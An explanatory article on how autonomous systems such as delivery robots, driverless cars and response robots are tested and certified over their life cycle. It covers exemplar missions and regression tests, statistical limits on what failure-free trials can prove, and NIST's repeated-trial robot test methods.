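# Test suites and exemplar missions for certifying autonomous systems over their life cycle

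## From a measured outcome to a repeatable test

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot, a survey drone or an uncrewed military vehicle. Before it is used among people, a regulator, a military test agency or sometimes only the manufacturer has to certify it, which means deciding that it is fit for a stated use. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from tests. After certification, the software changes, parts wear out and operators move the machine to new places, so engineers need tests they can repeat years later, with results they can compare with the first ones.

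People who want an autonomous system usually think in terms of outcomes, such as parcels delivered, crashes, injuries or broken traffic rules. Turning an outcome into a test that a team can run in an afternoon takes several steps, each of which loses some information about the outcome.

### Autonomy and the cases nobody can test

An autonomous system receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a robot on an assembly line, which is automated rather than autonomous because the factory controls everything around it and engineers can predict each of its decisions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) gives military testers a broader definition that covers anything that makes decisions from information about its environment, within the limits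 of a specific task. Testers need a definition because developers do not always identify such systems themselves. Porter and colleagues write that when a Pentagon office asked weapons and equipment programmes to report whether they involved artificial intelligence, it got no replies, although it had itself counted several hundred that did.

A system's *operating domain* is the set of places and conditions in which its makers intend it to work (in road-vehicle standards, the operational design domain, or ODD). *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the domain as the product of the ranges of everything that can vary: D = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₚ, with one factor for speed, one for road friction, one for lighting and so on. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. For a delivery robot waiting at a kerb, even a coarse sorting into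 five traffic speeds, four kinds of light, four of weather, six road widths, five ways for a van or hedge to block the view, and ten kinds of road user gives 24,000 combinations. At five minutes a run, testing each once would take 2,000 hours. With terrain, background clutter and adversaries added, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates billions to trillions of combinations.

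Testers therefore run only a sample of the possible tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* divides each range into bins, tests at the edges of the bins, and chooses the smallest set of tests in which every combination of bins for any *t* factors appears at least once. With *t* = 2, the kerb example needs about 60 tests instead of 24,000. But those tests can all miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as a cyclist behind a van at dusk.

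Engineers have long relied on sampling, and the Department of Defense concedes that incomplete coverage is not unique to autonomous systems. It is a bigger problem for them, though, partly because the machine now has to notice an untested situation and adjust, as a human operator used to do. Engineers can also use physics to predict how an ordinary structure will behave between tested conditions. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty will hold fifteen. A component that learned its behaviour from data may not follow such a physical model, and Porter and colleagues argue that testers who cannot see how a system reaches its decisions cannot infer much about scenarios they have not tried. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that advises the Pentagon, concludes that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every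 decision such a system could face.

### A delivery robot, from target to test

Porter and colleagues reduce any test to four choices: the tasks, their measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and the test points that allow conclusions across those conditions.

A company wants robots to carry parcels around a town. A *mission* is one complete delivery, from the depot to a door and back. The company's targets are fewer than 100 failed deliveries and fewer than one unsafe delivery per 10,000.

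Leahy and colleagues consider a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. If engineers tested this by counting accidents on the road, a hundred cars each driving ten hours a day would need 1,000 days to cover a million hours, and the public would share the road with unverified cars throughout. Engineers therefore *refine* the target into a set of functions that they can check one at a time. For conventional machines, they work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and controls must each be for the whole machine to meet the target. Leahy and colleagues think this practice will have to change for systems that interpret scenes and make plans, and that researchers still need ways to show that a refinement is correct and complete.

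Suppose the delivery robot crosses four streets per delivery on average, and the company allots half of its allowance for unsafe deliveries to crossings. The limit is then one unsafe crossing in 80,000. If a vehicle is dangerously close at one crossing in ten, the robot may misjudge at most one such encounter in 8,000. The one in ten is an estimate of *exposure*, which is how often a situation occurs in real use. If the true figure is one in five, the limit tightens to one misjudged encounter in 16,000.

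The remaining values follow from the road's width and the speeds of the robot and the cars. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second needs 5.3 seconds to cross an 8-metre road. With two seconds of margin it needs a gap of 7.3 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers 102 metres. The engineers can now write four functional requirements and a test for each. A test's *pass criterion* is the measurable condition a run must meet to succeed.

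| Requirement | Starting state | Procedure | Pass criterion | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive approaching vehicles | Robot at the kerb, clear view | Car approaches from 150 m at 50 km/h | Robot's log shows the car before it is 102 m away | 30: ten each in daylight, dusk and rain |
| Wait when the gap is too short | Robot at the kerb, route leads across | Car approaches from 70 m at 50 km/h | No wheel leaves the kerb until the car has passed | 30 |
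| Stop on command | Robot at full speed and full load, wet paving | Tester sends a stop command | Robot halts within 0.5 m | 20 |
| Make progress | Robot at the kerb, steady traffic | Drivers leave one 10-second gap a minute | Robot reaches the far kerb within three minutes | 20 |

The hundred runs are useful and the company should do them, but they fall far short of the target. A hundred clean runs are weak evidence about an error that may occur once in 8,000 encounters, and a confidence calculation can show exactly how weak. Repeating the same set-up more times would show how much the robot varies from run to run, as the Department of Defense points out, but not how it handles conditions missing from the table, such as cars at speeds other than 50 km/h or a blocked view.

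The list of requirements also omits some cases, such as a robot that gets stuck halfway across or a cyclist on the wrong side of the road. Adding requirements does not reliably fix this. In the Department of Defense's example, a team specifies how a robot arm should avoid objects while it picks up a tool. The team may contradict itself by requiring the arm to touch no objects and also to grasp the tool. Or it may list the objects to avoid, and then something not on the list enters the workspace. If the team instead writes only a general instruction to avoid collisions, the designer has too little to build from and the tester has nothing to measure.

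Leahy and colleagues note that engineers may be able to verify functions such as perceiving a car, deciding to wait and stopping, each at its own level, and still struggle to apply the results to the behaviour of the whole system. Suppose the robot's tracker loses the car for half a second as a van passes. The tracker still meets its requirement, because it logged the car in time. The decision software also passed its tests, but those used perfect tracks, and now it treats the road as empty. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) repeats this common criticism of component-by-component testing, but grants that testing the whole system in operation takes considerable effort, because someone must first find the parameters that describe the system, its surroundings and its tasks. The think tank CNAS (2025) also warns that technical scores for modules, and even for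 whole systems, may not reflect performance in operation.

### The exemplar mission

One remedy is to test a complete job. An *exemplar mission* is a standardised task chosen to represent a class of real tasks. For the delivery robot, the mission might be to leave the depot with a five-kilogram parcel, travel 1.2 kilometres, cross one street with signals and one without while a test driver approaches, get round a blocked pavement, hand over the parcel and return. This mission and the four tests in the table form a small *test suite*, a maintained set of tests with fixed starting situations, procedures and pass criteria.

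The closest official practice is the Department of Defense's task-based certification. Evaluators judge whether a system can perform the tasks its mission depends on, and certify it for a few tasks at first and more later, much as a trainee earns qualifications. The department acknowledges that realistic tasks take time to design and that some judgements of success are subjective. Exemplar missions have the further weakness that someone must choose one route to represent thousands.

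"Completed" and "completed safely" need separate criteria. Suppose the robot attempts the exemplar mission 50 times. In 46 runs it delivers the parcel without incident. In three it waits at the kerb until time runs out. In one it rolls out in front of a car, the driver brakes hard, and the parcel arrives on time. The completion score is 47 out of 50, which includes the run in which the driver braked hard. The safety score is 49, but a robot that never left the depot would score 50. The company has to set a limit for each measure and report both. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers similarly measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and, separately, how often it performs unintended tasks.

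South Korea certifies real robots of this kind. Since November 2023, according to IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea*, a pavement robot has had to undergo 16 tests, including tests of using crosswalks and staying inside its operating zone. The robot maker Newbility received a certificate in January 2024, and Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* reports that a robot must meet every criterion. But a maker can apparently leave out a test if it also gives up the activity. Shin (2026) reported in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* that Hyundai applied for its MobED Pro without the crosswalk tests and got the certificate in June 2026 with a ban on using crosswalks. The robot may travel at up to 10 km/h, but at no more than 5.86 km/h on slopes, and only within its operator's sight.

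Porter and colleagues similarly recommend that, for systems that are hard to certify, developers field the least risky capability first, under supervision, and record what the system would have done with the riskier ones. For example, a robot confined to pavements could log, at every kerb, when it would have crossed.

Tests like those in the table are part of *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements. *Validation* checks whether it meets the need behind those requirements, in conditions as realistic as possible. For example, a robot may stop within half a metre every time but still be useless in a town where traffic never leaves a 7.3-second gap.

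### When to run the tests again

During development, every software change gives engineers a reason to rerun the tests. A new detector might recognise cyclists better but take longer to process each image, so that the robot now steps out in front of cars it used to wait for. A failure, after a change, at something the system previously did correctly is called a *regression*, and a *regression test* is an existing test that engineers repeat to catch one. Developers who see the same suite every day can start building the system to pass those particular tests. For systems that learn from data, the Department of Defense manual therefore requires a separate set of test data that evaluators keep from the developers.

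First approval requires running the whole suite on one fixed *release* (a version of the software as put into service) and one hardware configuration, and the result applies only to that combination.

Each later update can invalidate earlier test results. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon policy calls for tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system switches between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Programme managers must also set criteria for when to retest a system after fielding, and the manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and model drift among the changes that call for re-evaluation. It also calls for the ability to return to an earlier version when a new one causes problems. An old version that returns to service needs testing too, since the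 streets may have changed since it was last used. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to test, because any result describes the system only as it was at the time. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown ground everywhere.

A new operating area can make the old tests wrong. If the delivery company moves to a town with 12-metre roads, the robot needs eight seconds to cross and, with the margin, a ten-second gap, so it must see a car at 139 metres. Passing the old test at 102 metres does not make a robot safe there, and the engineers have to change the pass criterion before they re-run the tests. They also have to do this when conditions change within the same town, for instance when the speed limit rises.

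Because hardware ages, engineers re-run the test after a set number of hours, after a repair, or when a monitor on the machine detects a problem. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects weakening brakes. The monitor alone does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to easier conditions or stop altogether, and engineers have to verify that fallback too. It makes sense for the delivery company to run the stopping test on the oldest robots in its fleet.

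Reasons to retire a robot include a failure that no repair can bring back within the limits and the end of the manufacturer's software updates, after which the robot no longer adapts to changes in the streets. If the company keeps such robots in service, it has to keep testing them. The suite should stay in use after they are retired, so that a successor can run the same exemplar mission and be compared with the machine it replaces.

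### What each kind of evidence can settle

The company's two targets call for more than one kind of evidence. Statistical theory gives the failure rate that a given number of failure-free runs can rule out. Repeated physical trials show whether a real machine, subject to problems such as mud and flat batteries, performs the same task reliably. Crash reports and driving data help to estimate exposure and supply the situations that belong in a suite. Engineers describe these situations first in words, then as ranges and then as fixed values. They can use simulation to search for rare combinations that would take too long to test on a track. Experiments on successive releases measure how often an update breaks something that worked. The crash records of deployed fleets come closest to measuring the outcome itself, but only after the public has taken the risk, and recalls reveal failures that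 earlier tests missed. Certification rules set out who must run which tests, when they must repeat them, and how the results fit into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its stated use.

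## What a finite number of passed tests can prove

Suppose the delivery robot passes all 30 runs of its waiting test. Its target was at most one misjudged encounter in 8,000. A short calculation shows how strongly 30 passes support the claim that the robot meets that target. The same calculation works for cars, aircraft computers and anything else that either passes or fails a trial.

### The zero-failure bound

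Suppose the robot has the same probability *p* of failing each run, and the result of one run has no effect on the next. It then passes one run with probability 1 − p, and *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that misjudges one encounter in fifty would be terrible, yet it would pass all 30 runs 55% of the time.

To get a bound, engineers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be surprising. By convention they set the threshold at 5%:

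(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system passes n tests without a failure, we can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Thirty passes rule out only rates above about one in ten. To support a claim of one in 8,000, the robot needs about 24,000 encounters without a failure. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p.

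The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of meeting its target, because that chance also depends on how good the robot was likely to be before testing, which the formula leaves out.

Good systems often fail this test too. A robot that is twice as good as its target, with one misjudgement in 16,000 encounters, has only a 22% chance of completing 24,000 encounters without a misjudgement. One that is ten times as good as the target has a 74% chance. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build a system much better than the target, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

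### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They treated each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109, and by the formula the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

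A car can still pass after one death, but the test has to be longer because the probability of a lucky result now includes the chance of exactly one death as well as none. Kalra and Paddock's formula for k failures gives about 435 million miles for one death and 578 million for two. The developer has to choose the mileage and the number of deaths allowed before the test begins. If it instead plans to stop at 275 million miles when there have been no deaths, and otherwise to continue to 435 million and allow one, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

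Showing that a failure rate is below a limit is easier than the other two tasks Kalra and Paddock consider, which are estimating the rate and showing that it is lower than the human rate.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
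| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate takes so many miles because the relative random error in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. An estimate within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row is for cars that are 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% risk of false approval. With 5 billion miles, the chance of detecting it would be only 50%. If the cars were 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

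Kalra and Paddock call these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed. The human fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers do not report every crash or injury. Because the human rate is uncertain and changes over time, a comparison with it needs even more miles.

### Two earlier results from aviation and software

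Aircraft engineers had already faced this problem, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until the first failure would take 114 years. A single failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

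Butler and Finelli examined two ways engineers had hoped to get around this. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They fitted such a trend to a program from which experimenters had removed six bugs. According to the trend, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been fixed, but the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

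The other hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But testers cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates. If joint failures in fact occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, and the testers will accept a figure that is hundreds of times too good. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. A car's main driving system and its separate safety monitor may also fail together, since fog may blind both.

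Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what an observer may expect after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t:

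t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 275 million miles without a death, such an observer should give even odds that the next 275 million miles will also be free of deaths. Likewise, the observer must see a billion hours of safe operation before giving even odds to another billion.

Claiming more after less testing requires a well-founded strong belief, before testing, that the system is good. Littlewood and Strigini considered the most obvious grounds for such a belief, the developer's record. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases that is 11 in 12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of a substandard release. That is hardly reassuring, and the figure depends on somebody having established that the first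 ten were good.

Other writers often credit the 1993 paper with a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no fixed limit, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. Computers had by then become fast enough to run far more simulated tests. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that this shifts the doubt to whether the software that runs the tests is trustworthy and correctly tells a pass from a failure.

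### Each release restarts the count

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test, but driverless cars change with each software release. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks, so that each release is driven for 12 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 3 per 12 million miles, or 25 per 100 million, about 23 times the human rate. To collect 275 million miles on one release, the company would have to freeze its software for more than two and a half years or run a fleet 23 times as large.

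If the fleet has driven 276 million miles over 23 releases without a death, the company may pool those miles, but the total bounds only the *average* death rate of the 23 releases. If 22 of them could never have killed anyone and the latest kills 25 people per 100 million miles, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of a record with no deaths. A fleet that had matched human drivers in every release would have the same chance. The pooled record cannot distinguish these two fleets, so it doesn't show whether the latest release, which all the passengers now ride with, is as safe as a human driver.

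Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair can add a new fault, that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that the only apparent way to be confident in one is to run the software for a long time afterwards. But in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe a case in which pooling data from before and after an update might be a fair approximation. If a simple safety system prevents most accidents, and developers leave it unchanged while retraining the main driving software, the overall accident rate may stay about the same. Zhao and colleagues add that retraining changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch. A developer who uses this argument would have to show that the safety system still catches the retrained software's mistakes.

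### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Zhao and colleagues offer a more general method, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference begins with a *prior*, a statement of how probable each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. When the results contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior for a new vehicle. In conservative inference, the assessor states just one or two beliefs, and the method uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that leads to the worst conclusion.

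For example, an assessor believes with probability θ that the car has met its engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is no higher than p, the human rate. After n miles without a death, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest of the probability just above p. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

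Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car has met this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure.

The strong belief therefore reduces the driving required by about 200 million miles, but it has to come from something other than driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on verification of a simple safety system, combined with records of how many similar systems verified in a similar way turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Such records are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

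A single death also eliminates the saving. The formula for an assessor who was 90% sure then requires about 1.56 billion miles, against 435 million by the classical method. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the assessor's 90% belief is in a car so safe that it would kill only once in a million billion miles. A death is almost impossible for such a car, so a single one moves nearly all the belief to the less safe alternative.

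To assess an update, the assessor must also judge how probable it is that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has driven its 69 million failure-free miles and ask how many the new one must drive to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles the new version needs | Time for a fleet driving 2 million miles a week |
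|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | 9.5 weeks |
| 80% | about 170 million | 85 weeks |

If the company is 99% sure that the update did no harm, the new release needs nine and a half weeks, but in the illustrative fleet its successor arrives after six. To finish within six weeks, the company would have to be about 99.4% sure. The 80% row requires more than the 69 million miles that an entirely new car would need. This looks paradoxical, but it happens because the assessor has a strong belief about the old version's quality and knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

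Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If a company is 99% sure of each one, and the doubts are independent, then after 23 updates it can be only 79% sure that none of them made the car worse. That puts it close to the bottom row of the table. Comparing two releases on the same tests can support the belief that an update did no harm, but only a very thorough comparison would justify being 99% sure.

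Regulators already use this kind of belief without putting a number on it. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the US rule that a new medical device may win simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and the French requirement that a changed railway be at least as safe as before. The paper also calculates how such a belief affects the failure rate an assessor can expect from a system that acts on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the replacement is 11%. Ten clean tests reduce it to 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to just over 0.1%. No further testing gets it below 0.1%,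 the limit that the assessor set for the old system, unless the assessor also has grounds to think that the old system may contain no faults.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. This prior looks cautious but is too optimistic, because the improvement may only have turned an awful system into a mediocre one. A mediocre system passes more tests but still fails in service, and a run of clean tests does little to rule it out. In one of their numerical examples, after 100,000 clean tests the worst case is 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, while this prior gives 0.9.

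A third approach is to limit how many people are at risk while the evidence accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a staged roll-out in which safe operation at one scale supports operation at a larger one. The assessor estimates how likely the next stage is to pass without an accident, which is much easier to support than a claim about the lifetime death rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle will never cause a death, but has no idea how dangerous it is if that is wrong. The chance of a first stage without deaths is then at least 90%. If that stage goes well, the chance of an equally long second stage without deaths is at least 97% even in the worst case, or 96% if the second stage is twice as long. The observer with no prior opinion would put these chances at 50% and 33%.

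This requires the vehicle and its surroundings to stay the same from stage to stage, so a release every six weeks or a move to a new city undermines it. The first stage also depends entirely on the 90%, when the public is already on the road with the vehicle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews more recent work that tries to use operation before a change to support claims about safety after it. One such method adds the assessor's confidence that the software is free of faults, which helps when the changed system has little mileage of its own, but it still requires a well-founded belief about the update.

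### Unrepresentative miles, dependent failures and rare hazards

Even for a single, frozen release, the most common objection to relying on the count of miles is that the test miles differ from the miles the vehicle will drive later. Suppose a fleet covers 275 million miles without a death, of which 1% are at night in heavy rain. Those 2.75 million miles only rule out a death rate above 109 per 100 million miles in those conditions. If the company then moves to a town where 10% of driving is at night in heavy rain, the old record is consistent with a death rate there of up to 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

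Testers can count failures separately for each kind of situation and weight the results by how often each occurs. *CUBICS* (2026) does this, updating each situation's failure probability as evidence comes in. This shows where evidence is missing, but it splits a limited number of miles into smaller groups, each with a weaker bound. Deliberately choosing difficult scenarios reveals more failures per test, but the pass rate then can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the road unless the testers know how often each scenario occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) therefore calls for firmer rules on when to stop testing, how much risk remains, and what testers may claim about a simulation's realism.

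Another objection is that test results may not be independent. The robot's 30 perception runs are split equally among daylight, dusk and rain. If light and weather determine the result, all ten runs in each condition will have the same result, and the 30 runs will provide only as much evidence as three. The bound then rises from about 10% to 63%. Miles driven may not be independent either, because a thousand cars with identical software on the same foggy morning may all make the same mistake. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to results that depend on each other, so assessors can at least find out how much their claim depends on assuming independence.

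Some hazards are so rare that each one turns up only once. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A car might have 1,000 different fatal weaknesses and meet each one once in 100 billion miles. Together they would kill one person per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. About three of them would show up in 275 million miles, and repairing all three would cut the death rate by only 0.3%. The zero-failure formula still applies, because it concerns the total rate, whatever the causes. But a test suite built from past accidents would contain few of the accidents to come.

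The records may be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad imagine a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software and makes 50,000 decisions, intervening twice for no reason and missing a danger twice. Many logs would record that there were four failures, but not which kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to make cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The detail is also hard to recover afterwards. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

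### Using commoner events

Much of this difficulty comes from how rare deaths are. If a farm or factory vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, the zero-failure formula requires about 3,000 miles without a failure, and Zhao and colleagues' method requires fewer than 1,000 if the prior belief is strong. On public roads, injuries and crashes are common enough to count. At the human rates in Kalra and Paddock's table, the illustrative fleet would have about 0.13 deaths, nine reported injuries and 23 reported crashes in the 12 million miles of one release.

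That is enough to test every release. If a release has at most four reported injuries in its six weeks, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the release's injury rate is below the human rate. A release with a fifth of the human injury rate passes this test 96% of the time, but one with half the human rate passes only 51% of the time, so a failed test would not prove that a release is dangerous. The company should preferably count crashes that injure someone, rather than injuries, and compare them with human crashes of the same kind, because injuries in the same crash are not independent events. The company also gets the result only after the release has spent six weeks on the road.

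Injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths. In the RAND figures, human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, but software that makes different mistakes may have a different ratio. A car that avoids nearly all low-speed collisions but very rarely drives into a stopped lorry on a motorway would have very few injuries on record before its first fatal crash.

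## Repeated physical trials of robots and uncrewed aircraft

A test team can find out in an afternoon whether a robot can usually climb a flight of stairs, although it cannot run enough trials to measure a death rate. The best-developed tests of this kind come from bomb disposal and firefighting, where robots are sent into places too dangerous for people.

In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Homeland Security began work on a suite of tests for these robots. The suite now has more than 50 test methods for ground, aerial and aquatic robots, and ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes them as they mature. People steer most of these robots by remote control, so a score measures the robot and its operator together. In an autonomous robot, software does the operator's job.

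### How responders' needs became apparatus

NIST holds workshops where responders and engineers break missions into elementary tasks. Each task becomes a test. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* lists the parts of a test as an apparatus that represents the task, a script for the operator, a metric, and a fault condition, such as a stuck vehicle or a software failure at the control station.

Bomb technicians, for example, need to inspect the underside of a car. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi at NIST describe a test for this job that uses a block with five small eye charts facing in slightly different directions. A tester attaches the block under a vehicle with magnets, and the robot's score is the number of charts the operator can read through its camera. If the tester puts each chart at the bottom of a 10-centimetre pipe, the robot also has to place its arm precisely. The block doesn't look like a bomb,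 but any laboratory can build an identical one from plumbing parts.

The apparatus also has to test robots weighing from 2 to 360 kilograms fairly. In one driving test, the robot travels along two parallel rails, which testers set to the width of its wheels or tracks so that every robot has the same margin before it falls off. Other tests get harder in stages. Testers can raise a hurdle 10 centimetres at a time, and the standard staircase can be as steep as 45 degrees, with wet steel treads.

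More than 20 tests usually apply to a given robot. Jacoff's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* tells testers to keep the robot's configuration the same for all of them, so that the results expose trade-offs. A long, heavy arm helps a robot reach into a lorry's cab but may tip it over on the stairs. If the maker could change arms between tests, it could earn high scores with two different robots, neither of which could do both jobs. Testers photograph the robot against a measured backdrop to record what they tested. For an autonomous robot, the fixed configuration should include the software release and its settings, since a maker could otherwise use cautious settings for the safety tests and bold ones for the speed tests.

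The manufacturer supplies an expert operator, who works out of sight and earshot of the robot, as in a real emergency. The expert's score is the best the robot can do, and fire services and bomb squads express their own operators' scores as a percentage of it. They repeat the tests over the years because operators' skills fade quickly.

### What 10 to 30 repetitions show

A robot could climb a set of stairs once by luck, so NIST requires repeated trials. A robot passes if it completes 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with no more than one, or 30 with no more than three. Jacoff and colleagues describe this standard as roughly 80% reliability with 80% confidence.

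Ten consecutive passes support a reliability of only 74% at 95% confidence under the zero-failure formula, and thirty support about 90%. At NIST's lower confidence level of 80%, ten passes support 85%. The full rule is more lenient than requiring ten consecutive passes, because a robot that fails at the first stage gets two more chances. The table gives the probability that a robot passes, assuming independent repetitions.

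| True reliability | Passes within 10 repetitions | Passes within 30 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% | 70% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A robot with a true reliability of 80% passes one time in five, which matches NIST's 80% confidence. The extra repetitions mainly help reliable robots. A robot that is 95% reliable would fail the ten-run test 40% of the time, but it nearly always passes once the extra repetitions are allowed.

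The rule is much weaker as a regression test. If a software update reduced a robot's reliability from 99% to 95%, the robot would fail five times as often in service but still pass 95% of the time. Engineers would need 59 runs without a fault to show with 95% confidence that reliability exceeds 95%, and a robot with 99% reliability would manage that only 55% of the time.

Most of the shorter tests take less than an hour, and a reliable robot can complete the whole suite in about three days. Some facilities fit on a single lorry, and a team of eight to ten people can set one up in about eight hours.

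### From scores to purchases

NIST has put the results into a database where buyers enter the capabilities they need and see which robots have demonstrated all of them. It sets no overall pass mark. When no robot meets every requirement, NIST notes that relaxing even one can bring several robots back onto the list. Its bar charts also have gaps where a robot was withheld from a test, which a buyer should probably take as a warning.

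*The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* (Saidi, 2026) reports that the programme had informed purchases worth more than $300 million by June 2026. This shows that buyers find the scores useful. Showing that high-scoring robots also fail less often in real emergencies would require comparing the scores with field records.

### A benchmark for humanoid robots

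Buyers of humanoid robots have no such database. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), Aaron Prather of ASTM wrote that there was still no agreed way to measure what these machines can do, and that "marketing videos have filled the gap."

NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, proposed in April 2026, is a small set of tasks that any commercial humanoid should be able to do, mostly adapted from existing NIST tests. The tasks cover walking, handling objects, doing both at once, working in confined spaces, and minimal reasoning about the scene. NIST plans to give the apparatus free to some US manufacturers and test centres. Manufacturers may test their own robots or have NIST or another centre do it.

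NIST intends to publish combined results under agreements that protect the manufacturers. These results would show what the field as a whole can do, but a buyer choosing between two robots needs each robot's score. NIST will also publish the apparatus designs so that developers can train robots on physical or virtual copies. This should speed up development, but a good score may then partly reflect practice on that exact apparatus.

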